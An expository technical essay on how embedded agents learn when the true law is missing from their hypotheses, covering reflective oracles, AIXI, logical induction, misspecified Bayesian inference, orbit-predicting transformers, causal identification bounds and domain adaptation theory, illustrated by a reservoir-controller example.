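Reflective oracles, which MIRI credits to Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, provide a general solution. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer can. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even when that program consults the oracle.

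Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, which leaves a probability of exactly one half, where the oracle may answer at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent.

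With such an oracle, agents can give positive probability to each other's true behaviour. Self-reference alone therefore doesn't prevent an agent from having a correct model of a world that contains it, although the correct forecast may be no better than a coin flip. But the agents in these proofs have unlimited computing power, so the solution doesn't help a small agent.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as the rest of the world. Their hypothesis class contains every computable universe and the universes that contain such agents. They note as a drawback that if a program might run forever, a reflective oracle can split the probability of that outcome between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way. They propose a different oracle that avoids this, but agents using it must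 all share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

Meulemans and colleagues also show that a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent that believes any departure from its routine would be catastrophic never departs from it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. For example, a controller convinced that opening a certain gate would crack the dam will never find out that the gate is safe. They prove that for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make every agent's policy look optimal and that experience never contradicts.

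### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction (1964) is an attempt to define a hypothesis class that includes every predictor a computer could run. Each program's prior probability is the chance that a universal computer would read it from a series of coin flips. A particular program of n bits has probability 2^−n, so shorter programs start with higher probability. The learner treats each program as a hypothesis about its observations and updates by Bayes' rule.

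Bayesian prediction never does much worse than any hypothesis in its prior, so the learner's total log loss exceeds that of a 100-bit program by at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69 nats, however much data it sees. A similar bound holds for every computable predictor, even if the world is not computable.

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, chooses the action with the highest expected reward under Solomonoff's mixture of programs. MIRI points out that the guarantee for Solomonoff's predictions doesn't carry over to actions. The existing proofs that AIXI or its variants act well assume that the true environment is in the hypothesis class.

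No computer can run either method exactly. The probability of an observation depends on which programs will eventually output it, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for every program. His proof constructs a program that does the opposite of whatever the supposed decider predicts, much as the road builders do with the map. A computer can approach Solomonoff's prior probabilities from below by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to tell how close it is.

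AIXI also has no grain of truth about worlds that contain another AIXI. Its hypothesis class includes only worlds whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. Meulemans and colleagues explain that AIXI's own behaviour can't be approximated this way, so a world containing an AIXI falls outside the class.

### Knowing a law but not its consequences

Even an agent that knows the exact law of its world may be unable to work out what follows from it. Kumar and colleagues use Rule 110, a world made of a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a table with eight entries states the whole law. (The number 110 in binary, 01101110, lists the entries.)

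Despite this simplicity, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given an infinite row, so no procedure can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. An agent inside such a world would have difficulty even with short forecasts. If each step of the agent's computation takes several steps of the world, it will fall behind the world when simulating it cell by cell.

Kumar and colleagues showed neural networks only 16 cells of a 32-cell row and had them predict what those cells would hold up to 16 steps later. At longer prediction horizons, doubling a network's capacity roughly halved its error. The networks had to learn the rule governing the cells from data, but knowing it would not have been enough to predict them with certainty. With each step, the influence of the hidden cells moves one cell further in from both edges of the view, so after eight steps the rule and the current view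 no longer guarantee the value of any visible cell. This uncertainty comes from missing observations, like the controller's uncertainty about wet soil, and extra computing power alone would not remove it.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply, and it comes from a lack of computation rather than a lack of data about the world. For example, the definition of π fixes its digit at position 10^100, but nobody has computed that digit. A sensible person would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one tenth. Standard Bayesian theory instead requires a probability of one for the correct digit, because it assumes that an agent knows everything its beliefs imply.

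MIRI explains why an agent can't solve this problem by assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and updating them whenever someone proves something. A result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with everything a rich enough mathematical theory implies. The agent's prior therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs can swing back and forth forever as it learns more true facts.

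The classical test of rational belief is that nobody can construct a set of bets certain to make the agent lose money. This test is too strict for an agent with limited computing power, because someone who has worked out more consequences can always find such bets. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a weaker standard. It treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true. The logical induction criterion requires only that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

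Some computable procedures meet this criterion, whereas Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. If prices meet it, they tend to 1 for every provable claim and 0 for every disprovable one, and together they approach a consistent set of probabilities. If no efficient method predicts very distant digits of π better than chance, the price of each possible value for those digits tends to one tenth.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. The criterion allows a trader to make a large but finite profit before the prices settle, and it doesn't limit how long any particular price takes to become accurate. A controller could meet the criterion and still make an unreasonable forecast for tonight's flood.

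### Can a small agent hold a true law of a large world?

The main objection to the size argument is that laws can be much shorter than the worlds they govern. Rule 110 takes eight bits to write down, so an agent with 10 bits of state could store it even in a world with a million times as many states as the agent. Proposition 3 lists behaviours that an automaton cannot produce, but it doesn't rule out an automaton storing the rule of the Game of Life. An agent's size limits how much detail it can record about the current state of its world, but doesn't necessarily prevent it from including a law in its model.

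Demski and Garrabrant have taken both sides of this question. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), they ask how an agent can reason if it cannot store even one valid hypothesis about how the world works. But in the MIRI essay, they concede that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and starting conditions but be able to infer their consequences only roughly.

The disagreement depends on what counts as holding a hypothesis. A short description of the law may fit in the agent's memory, but to apply Bayes' rule, the agent must compute the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, which it may be unable to do. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory, relaxes this requirement by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

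This problem is more serious when the law takes more computation to test. Rule 110 is one of 256 rules of its type, and an agent could identify the right one by seeing each of the eight three-cell combinations once and noting what the middle cell did next. But if a law has observable effects only after a very long calculation, an agent could store the true law without being able to tell it from a false one.

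An agent that cannot derive what it needs from the basic laws must also learn higher-level ones. The same physics governs snow, soil and steel gates, but the controller cannot compute a flood from the motion of atoms. It needs separate rules for runoff, melting and seepage, each of which is approximate and holds only under certain conditions. These rules take up memory beyond what the basic laws need. Leung's example shows that when memory is scarce, the best design may leave out a law that could be true. An agent's limited size can therefore keep it from holding some laws, even if the most basic ones would fit.

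The controller's limited size doesn't explain why it missed the snowmelt flood. It had room for the few extra numbers that a simple melting formula needs. A much larger controller with the same hypothesis class would also have missed the flood.

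## What does an agent learn when the true law is not among its hypotheses?

The reservoir controller's formulas use only rain, so all of them are wrong for a river that also carries snowmelt. Bayes' rule can still make the controller almost certain of one of them, and statisticians have known since the 1960s which one it will usually be.

### Why the least bad hypothesis wins

In the earlier example, where the river floods on 30 per cent of days, suppose the controller starts with two equally probable hypotheses, which put the chance of a flood at 10 per cent and 50 per cent. Each day, the odds in favour of the 50 per cent hypothesis are multiplied by the probability it gave the day's outcome, divided by the probability the other hypothesis gave it. A flood multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a day without a flood multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

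The logarithm of the odds is easier to follow, because the daily factors then add up. For hypotheses q₁ and q₂ and outcomes y₁ to yₙ,

ln(odds after n days) = ln(starting odds) + Σ ln [ q₁(yᵢ) / q₂(yᵢ) ].

If the days are independent draws from a true distribution p, the average term in this sum approaches its expected value, by the law of large numbers. That expected value is q₂'s average log loss minus q₁'s. The loss that even a perfect forecaster would suffer cancels out, which leaves

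KL(p ‖ q₂) − KL(p ‖ q₁).

In the long run, the log odds therefore grow in proportion to n in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence from the truth.

In the example, the divergence is 0.154 for the 10 per cent hypothesis and 0.082 for the 50 per cent one. Both are wrong by 20 percentage points, but each flood counts heavily against the first. After 1,000 days with 300 floods, the odds in favour of 50 per cent are about 10^31 to 1. Over a shorter record, chance can still put the worse hypothesis ahead. After 100 days, the 10 per cent hypothesis would lead if the river had flooded on 26 days or fewer.

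Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set typically consists of the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the true law. If the model is correct, it contains only the true law.

The argument above requires the data to be regular enough for averages to converge, as they do for independent draws from one source. The best hypothesis must also have a finite divergence, because a hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that happens is eliminated at once. In an infinite class, the prior must give some weight to the neighbourhood of the best hypothesis, and the class must not be so rich that some new hypothesis always happens to fit the noise. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification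 in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, use conditions of these last two types to derive how fast the posterior concentrates.

The posterior may never settle if several hypotheses are equally good. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner can only believe that heads has a probability of one quarter or three quarters. Each head triples the odds in favour of three quarters, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, heads or tails will typically lead by about 100, which makes the odds about 10^47 to 1. But in an endless series of tosses the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so the learner keeps swinging between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even though the model is wrong. Exponential models, which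 include the normal and Poisson distributions, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

### The winner depends on where the data fall

The KL divergence is an average over the data, so the best false hypothesis can change when the data change. Let x be a day's rainfall and y the inflow it causes, in convenient units. Suppose the true law is y = x², plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The controller's only hypotheses are straight lines through zero, y = ax, with the same noise.

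With normally distributed noise, the divergence at a given x is (x² − ax)² divided by twice the noise variance. Minimising the average divergence therefore means minimising the average of (x² − ax)². Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = E[x³] / E[x²],

where E is the average over the rainfall the controller has seen. If rainfall is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75. If it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is 3.75/2.33, or about 1.61. The river obeys the same law in both cases. A controller that could consider y = ax² would find a = 1 from either set of data.

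After 10,000 days of light rain, between 0 and 1, the controller's posterior for the slope has a standard deviation of 0.1/√(10,000/3), or about 0.0017, so it assigns nearly all its probability to slopes between 0.746 and 0.754. The line's error does little harm in light rain, because the line typically misses the curve by about 0.11, roughly the size of the noise. But when a storm brings rainfall of 2, the controller predicts an inflow of 1.5, and the true value is 4.

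The controller's stated uncertainty does not reflect this error. After a million days of light rain, the standard deviation of the slope would shrink to 0.00017, but the prediction for the storm would still be 1.5. Letting the controller estimate the noise as well would not help much. Its estimate would approach 0.15 instead of 0.1, which matches the size of its errors on light rain, but its error on the storm would be almost 17 times as large.

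Covariate shift, a change in the inputs but not in the law, is more dangerous for a misspecified learner, meaning one whose hypotheses don't include the true law. Such a learner, trained on light rain, has learned only the best approximation for light rain, while a learner whose hypotheses include the true law can apply what it learned there to heavy rain. If the agent's actions affect which inputs it sees, they also affect which false hypothesis fits best.

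### The guarantee that survives

The bound on a Bayesian learner's total log loss holds even when every hypothesis is false, and its proof is short. Before any data arrive, a Bayesian learner's probability for a whole sequence of observations e is the average of its hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the prior π. That average is at least as large as any one of its terms:

P(e) ≥ π(h) · h(e), for every hypothesis h.

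Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

learner's total log loss ≤ h's total log loss − ln π(h).

The bound holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary picks. In MIRI's terms, the learner would come to trust a better hypothesis completely, and so copy it, before falling further behind than the bound allows.

The learner with the fair coin therefore never falls more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, behind the better of its two hypotheses, however often it switches which one it favors. But both hypotheses are poor, so over 10,000 tosses the learner typically loses about 1,400 nats more than someone who gives heads a probability of one half every time.

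The bound also applies to the total loss, so a long run of good forecasts can offset a series of terrible ones. Suppose the rainfall controller's prior was spread evenly over 1,000 slopes between 0 and 10, including 2, which would have predicted the storm correctly. The controller's total loss can then never exceed that of slope 2 by more than ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Its loss on the storm was about 312 nats higher than slope 2's, but its loss over the 10,000 days of light rain was about 260,000 nats lower. It could therefore repeat its mistake more than 800 times without exceeding the bound. It would improve over that time, but slowly, because the old data still count. After 100 storms of the same size, its slope would have risen only to about 0.88, and it would predict an inflow of about 1.8.

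### What the guarantee does not cover

In the MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant list problems that can arise without realizability if an agent needs more than a good total log loss. The posterior can oscillate forever, and the agent's probabilities may not be calibrated, so events to which it assigns a probability of 75 per cent may not happen 75 per cent of the time. The learner in the coin example has both problems. It almost always puts the chance of heads near 25 or 75 per cent and keeps switching between them, but heads comes up half the time in either case.

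Estimates of averages can be wrong by any amount. Suppose floods cause no damage on half of ordinary days and damage of 1 on the other half, while one day in 1,000 has a disaster that causes damage of a million. Hypothesis A gives the correct probabilities for ordinary days but puts the chance of a disaster at two in 1,000. Hypothesis B gives the correct chance of a disaster but puts the chance of damage on an ordinary day at 55 per cent. A's divergence from the true law is about 0.0003 and B's is 0.005, so the learner settles on A and expects average damage of about 2,000 a day, twice the true figure. If a disaster caused damage of a billion, the learner would be wrong by a million a day and just as sure of A, because log loss does not depend on how much an outcome matters.

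The last two items on the list are estimating latent variables, which the agent infers but never observes, and identifying causes. A controller that infers soil wetness but does not model snow would attribute a snowmelt flood to saturated ground. If melting snow raised one stream a few hours before its neighbour, the controller might conclude that the first stream feeds the second. Its forecasts could be reasonably good in both cases, but it would be wrong about the effects of draining the soil or damming the first stream.

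### When Bayes misses the best hypothesis

In the cases so far, the learner at least finds the best of its hypotheses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a simple problem in which the learner fails to find it.

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is normally distributed noise around zero. On tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The learner fits polynomial curves of any degree up to 50, and its only mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The flat line y = 0 is the correct curve and has the smallest KL divergence from the true law in the class. The prior also gives substantial weight to the simplest model, which contains this line. The points at zero lie exactly on the line, so they ought to make the problem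 easier.

With 100 points, about half of them at zero, standard Bayes produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, which made the noise assumption true, the same method did very well. In their main experiments they replaced the powers of x with separate random inputs and got essentially the same result. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards increasingly complex models.

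By the law of large numbers, any single complex hypothesis will eventually fit the data worse than the flat line, but a rich class always contains others that still fit at least as well. The theorems that guarantee concentration on the best hypothesis need stronger conditions when the model is wrong, and this problem doesn't meet them. In a related test with one large model of fixed size, Bayesian inference did recover, but it needed far more data than with a correct model.

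Averaging the hypotheses causes the problem. No single hypothesis can have small noise at zero and large noise elsewhere, but a mixture of them can come close. If many wiggly curves all pass near zero at x = 0 and spread out on either side, their combined forecast is narrow in the middle and broad elsewhere, like the data. Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the learner's averaged forecast has a better log loss than the best single hypothesis. The wiggly curves that let the mixture fit the noise also spoil its squared error, because they are bad estimates of y. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is fine if only log loss matters.

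Their repair is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior:

posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) · [h(data)]^η.

This is Bayes' rule when η = 1, and the learner never updates when η = 0. A rate of 0.4 makes 100 observations count roughly as 40. If a single observation would raise a hypothesis's probability from one half to two thirds under Bayes' rule, a rate of one half raises it only to 0.59.

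The right rate depends on the unknown truth, so their method, SafeBayes, estimates it from the data. For each of a series of rates, it goes through the data in order and, before each observation, computes the posterior from the earlier ones. It then records the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior, and chooses the rate with the lowest total. A Bayesian would instead score the averaged forecast, but this tends to select a rate close to one because hypercompression makes that forecast look good.

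In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments it had much lower squared error than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and was hardly worse when the model was right. The evidence that Bayes fails here comes from simulations, although Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar failure in a more artificial problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say more study is needed to determine whether this happens with real data.

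A lower learning rate wouldn't help the rainfall controller. At 0.4, the standard deviation of its slope would rise from 0.0017 to 0.0027, and the controller would still predict an inflow of 1.5 for the storm. SafeBayes helps a learner find the best hypothesis in its class, but here the hypothesis that works best for light rain mispredicts the storm.

An outside observer will also find it hard to tell whether a learner has departed from Bayes' rule or just has a wrong model. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that when there are finitely many possible states and the prior gives each some probability, almost any pattern of changing beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule applied to some false model of the signals. A learner that reacts slowly to evidence, for example, may be following Bayes' rule exactly but treating its instruments as unreliable.

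### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A neural network has no list of hypotheses to inspect, but researchers can study its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to settle on when several fit the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics.

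They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained on 20 billion tokens, the units into which the data was divided. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training set had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

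Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network used anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. The network predicted the force poorly at the remaining points. As a control, they gave the same examples to a simple method that also had the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the answers from the most similar cases. This method predicted the forces well, so the examples contained enough information to predict them.

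Next they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then described its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best reproduces a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't depend on distance. When applied to the control method's predictions, symbolic regression found Newton's law all five times.

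In a broader test that did not depend on force, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of the true masses, positions and velocities, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar states. Because the original solar systems had suns much heavier than their planets, Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass and got nearly the same results.

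They also tried three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received the full orbit and ten of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. The models had been trained on plenty of text about gravity, so access to a law evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. But this was a small test, and the models are no longer the strongest available.

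Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks keep the information they need for their original task and lose other details of the board. Networks trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

### Can a different design learn the law?

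Some setting of the orbit network's weights might represent Newton's law, so the network's failure may not be misspecification in the strict sense. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that design choices made the law hard to find.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information that neighbouring bins were close together in space. After training, Liu and colleagues could recover position from the network's internal representation of the bins with an R² of only about 0.86. A network with such a distorted map of space can't calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

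They therefore used continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding noise to the input positions during training. The network's representation then depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newtonian mechanics because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

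The network with the longer history described orbits as ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did decades before Newton explained their shape. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the network with the shorter history, because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. Training that rewards only accurate forecasts therefore does not steer a network towards the force law, and may steer it towards the ellipse.

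This is good evidence that the original failure was not inevitable, but it doesn't show that the redesigned network would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues showed that the redesigned network contains information about force, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses such information on a new task. The newer experiment also kept the sun's mass fixed, so it could not test how force depends on mass. And the designers knew in advance that two positions were enough, but a researcher studying an unknown law would not know this.

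Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the tokens and added physics to the training. In one version, the network also had to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its average squared error in forecasting positions fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Results without the angular momentum task varied widely between training runs, but the version with it had the lower error in all five matched pairs. Part of the gain came from the extra information in the training targets. When both versions received velocities and masses as inputs, the error was 0.23 without the task and 0.14 with it, and the version with the task had the lower error in only three of five pairs.

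Predicting forces remained difficult. Christou and colleagues gave each network 25 examples of the true force per orbit and measured how well its predicted directions matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is a right angle. The unaided network scored 0.34. The best of nine designs, which used positions relative to the star and an extra objective about how each body's representation changes over time, scored 0.54, equivalent to an error of about 57 degrees. Each score comes from a single pretraining run. Gravity always pulls a planet straight towards its star, so the correct direction follows from their positions, which the network was given. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without retraining, the best design's score fell to 0.41, although the star's mass does not affect the force's direction at a given position.

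## What does past data leave undetermined when conditions change?

The rainfall controller mispredicted the storm because its hypothesis class did not include the true law. However, some laws fit everything an agent has observed equally well but predict different outcomes after a change. An agent may then have the true law in its class and unlimited past data, yet have no grounds for preferring that law to a false one.

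Two fields study this problem. Causal inference is the study of what will happen when someone acts on a system they have only observed, and domain adaptation is the study of how well a predictor trained in one setting will work in another.

### Two causal models with identical data

Suppose two streams, east and west, drain the hills above the reservoir. Each runs high on half of all days and low on the other half, and they have always been high or low together. Let X be 1 when the east stream runs high and 0 when it runs low, and define Y the same way for the west stream.

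At least two explanations fit these records. In the common-cause model, melting snow, which the controller doesn't measure, raises both streams. In the chain model, the east stream feeds the west stream through an underground channel. If U is a hidden fair coin flip that stands for the snow, the rules are

common cause: X = U, Y = U;

chain: X = a fair coin flip, Y = X.

In both models, Y equals X every day and each value comes up half the time, so no record of the two streams, however long, is evidence for one model over the other.

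The models make different predictions about interventions. Suppose the controller pumps water into the east stream until it runs high. In a causal model, this intervention, written do(X = 1), replaces the rule that normally sets X and leaves the other rules unchanged. Under the common-cause model, the pump has no effect on the snow, so the west stream runs high with probability one half. The chain model sets Y equal to X, so the west stream always runs high.

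The records do limit the answer, even though they can't settle it. On half of all days, the east stream would have run high without the pump. Pumping changes nothing on those days, so the west stream runs high too, which contributes 0.5 to the probability. On the other days, the east stream would have run low, and the controller has never seen what the west stream does when someone raises the east stream on such a day. It might never run high, which adds nothing, or always run high, which adds another 0.5. The probability therefore lies between 0.5 and 1. In general,

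Suppose past data give the joint distribution of two binary variables, X and Y, and an agent now sets X to 1 instead of just observing it. Without further assumptions, the data only bound the probability that Y = 1: P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) ≤ P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0). The bounds differ by P(X = 0) because the data don't show what Y would have been in the cases where X was 0 if X had been set to 1.

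The common-cause model gives the lowest probability in this range and the chain model gives the highest. Other models cover the values in between. For example, if snow feeds both streams and the underground channel is also open on a random half of days, the probability is 0.75.

The width of the range is P(X = 0), the proportion of days on which the east stream runs low by itself. A longer record would give a more precise estimate of this proportion but would not reduce it. If the east stream ran high on 90 per cent of days, the range would be only 0.1 wide, because pumping would rarely create a situation that the records don't cover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) traces bounds of this kind to work by James Robins, Charles Manski and Judea Pearl between 1989 and 1999.

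The causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. It concerns three levels of question: what tends to occur together, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. Under the theorem, an agent generally can't answer questions at one level using only data from a lower level. It needs data from the higher level or assumptions about how its data arose.

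A randomised trial supplies data from the second level. Each day the controller flips a coin to decide whether to hold the east stream high or low. Because the coin has nothing to do with the snow, the two groups of days have the same mix of weather on average. If the west stream ran low on even one day when the east stream was held high, that would refute the chain model. If it ran high on ten such days in a row, the odds in favour of the chain would rise by a factor of 1,024. The uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, like the uncertainty about the hidden bit in Young's two-region example.

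Questions at the third level remain unanswered even after a trial. Suppose half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of all patients while preventing the other half from recovering. The proportion it harms could therefore be anything from zero to one half. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

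### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Bellot and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an observer who wants to predict what an agent will do in new conditions. The observer has seen the agent's decisions, their circumstances and their results, but can't inspect its world model. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its model predicts will give the best result on average, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the training environment.

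In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at a healthy level in 40 per cent of patients. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree exactly on how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment in training. The models give opposite advice for the new patients:

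| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in training, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Recovery with the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery with the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |
| Range consistent with the training data | 20–80% | 40–100% |

The last row follows from the same argument as the bounds for the streams. With treatment B, 40 per cent of all patients had healthy blood pressure and recovered, so the second drug changes nothing for them. The other 60 per cent would have had a different blood pressure without the second drug, and any number of them might recover once the drug makes it healthy.

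According to the paper's first theorem, when the agent has no further information about the patient, an observer can rule out a decision if and only if the worst possible result of some alternative is better than the decision's best possible result. Here the ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90 per cent of training patients had had healthy blood pressure, and 80 per cent of those had recovered with B but only 30 per cent with A, the ranges would have been 72 to 82 per cent for B and 27 to 37 per cent for A. The observer could then be sure that the agent would not choose A.

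The agent has the same difficulty as the observer. Both models predict the effects of both treatments perfectly in training, so the agent's experience there gives it no reason to prefer the true one. It might settle on either, perhaps because one is simpler to represent. Competence in a single environment therefore doesn't determine an agent's causal model, and theorems that recover such a model from a capable agent have to assume more than competence in one environment.

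Experiments that set some of the relevant variables can narrow the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that some part of its environment will work differently, not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. Data on the new patients' characteristics would provide a bound, though in the example it is still too loose to exclude either treatment.

These limits apply to an idealised agent, and relaxing the assumptions generally makes prediction harder. With exact grounding, the agent might believe that B is worse than A by as much as 40 percentage points. If its beliefs about the training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event), the maximum gap rises to 55 points. An observer who could examine the agent's internals might make better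 predictions, but the theorems don't cover that case.

### A bound for a new domain

Domain adaptation deals with a more ordinary change, the use of a predictor in a new place or population. The learner has labelled examples (inputs with their outcomes) from a source domain and must predict outcomes in a target domain, where it usually sees only inputs. For instance, a flood classifier trained in one valley might have to work in a neighbouring valley that has rain gauges but no record of floods.

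Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed the best-known guarantee between 2007 and 2010. For any hypothesis h in the class, and leaving aside errors from finite samples,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ.

The source error is how often h misclassifies inputs in the source domain. D measures how much the inputs of the two domains differ, relative to the hypothesis class. Any two hypotheses in the class disagree at some rate in each domain, and D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single hypothesis in the class achieves.

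To prove the bound, let h* be the hypothesis that achieves λ. When h is wrong about a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement in the target domain. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source domain by at most D. When they disagree about a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Since h*'s source and target errors sum to λ, h's target error is at most its source error plus D plus λ. If the flood classifier has a source error of 4 per cent, D is 10 percentage points and λ is 2 per cent, its error in the new valley is at most 16 per cent.

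A learner can estimate the first two terms. It can get the source error from labelled source data. Estimating D takes only unlabelled inputs from both valleys, because D reflects how well a classifier built from pairs of hypotheses can tell which valley an input came from. D is zero if the best such classifier does no better than chance, and 1 if it is always right, in which case the bound is useless. A richer hypothesis class makes the two domains easier to tell apart. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two mixed samples that a linear classifier can't separate but a non-linear one can. Enlarging the class may therefore lower λ while raising D.

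The learner can't estimate λ, because λ depends on outcomes in the target domain. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*. Points fall in clusters above and below a horizontal line, and in the source domain the upper points belong to class 1 and the lower points to class 0. The classes stay the same in one version of the target domain and are swapped in another. The learner gets the same labelled source points and unlabelled target points in both versions, so it produces the same classifier. That classifier uses height, and it labels every target point correctly in the first version and incorrectly in the second. For classifiers that use only height, λ is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second.

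Mehra and colleagues also prove a lower bound on target error. Combined with the known upper bound, it shows that target error differs from the mismatch between the two domains' labelling rules by at most the source error plus a measure of the difference in inputs. If a learner reduces the source error and the input difference to zero, its target error equals the mismatch, which it has never observed.

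### When matching the domains makes things worse

Many adaptation methods nevertheless try to reduce the two terms they can estimate. They train a network to convert inputs into features with the same distribution in both domains, and to classify the source examples correctly from those features. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that a network can achieve both aims and still fail completely on the target domain.

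In their counterexample, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the outcome is 1 for inputs above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 for inputs below 1½. A hypothesis that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, is always right in both domains.

Suppose the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly. But the outcome is 1 for source features above ½ and for target features below ½. Any prediction from a given feature is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's error rates in the two domains always add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target input.

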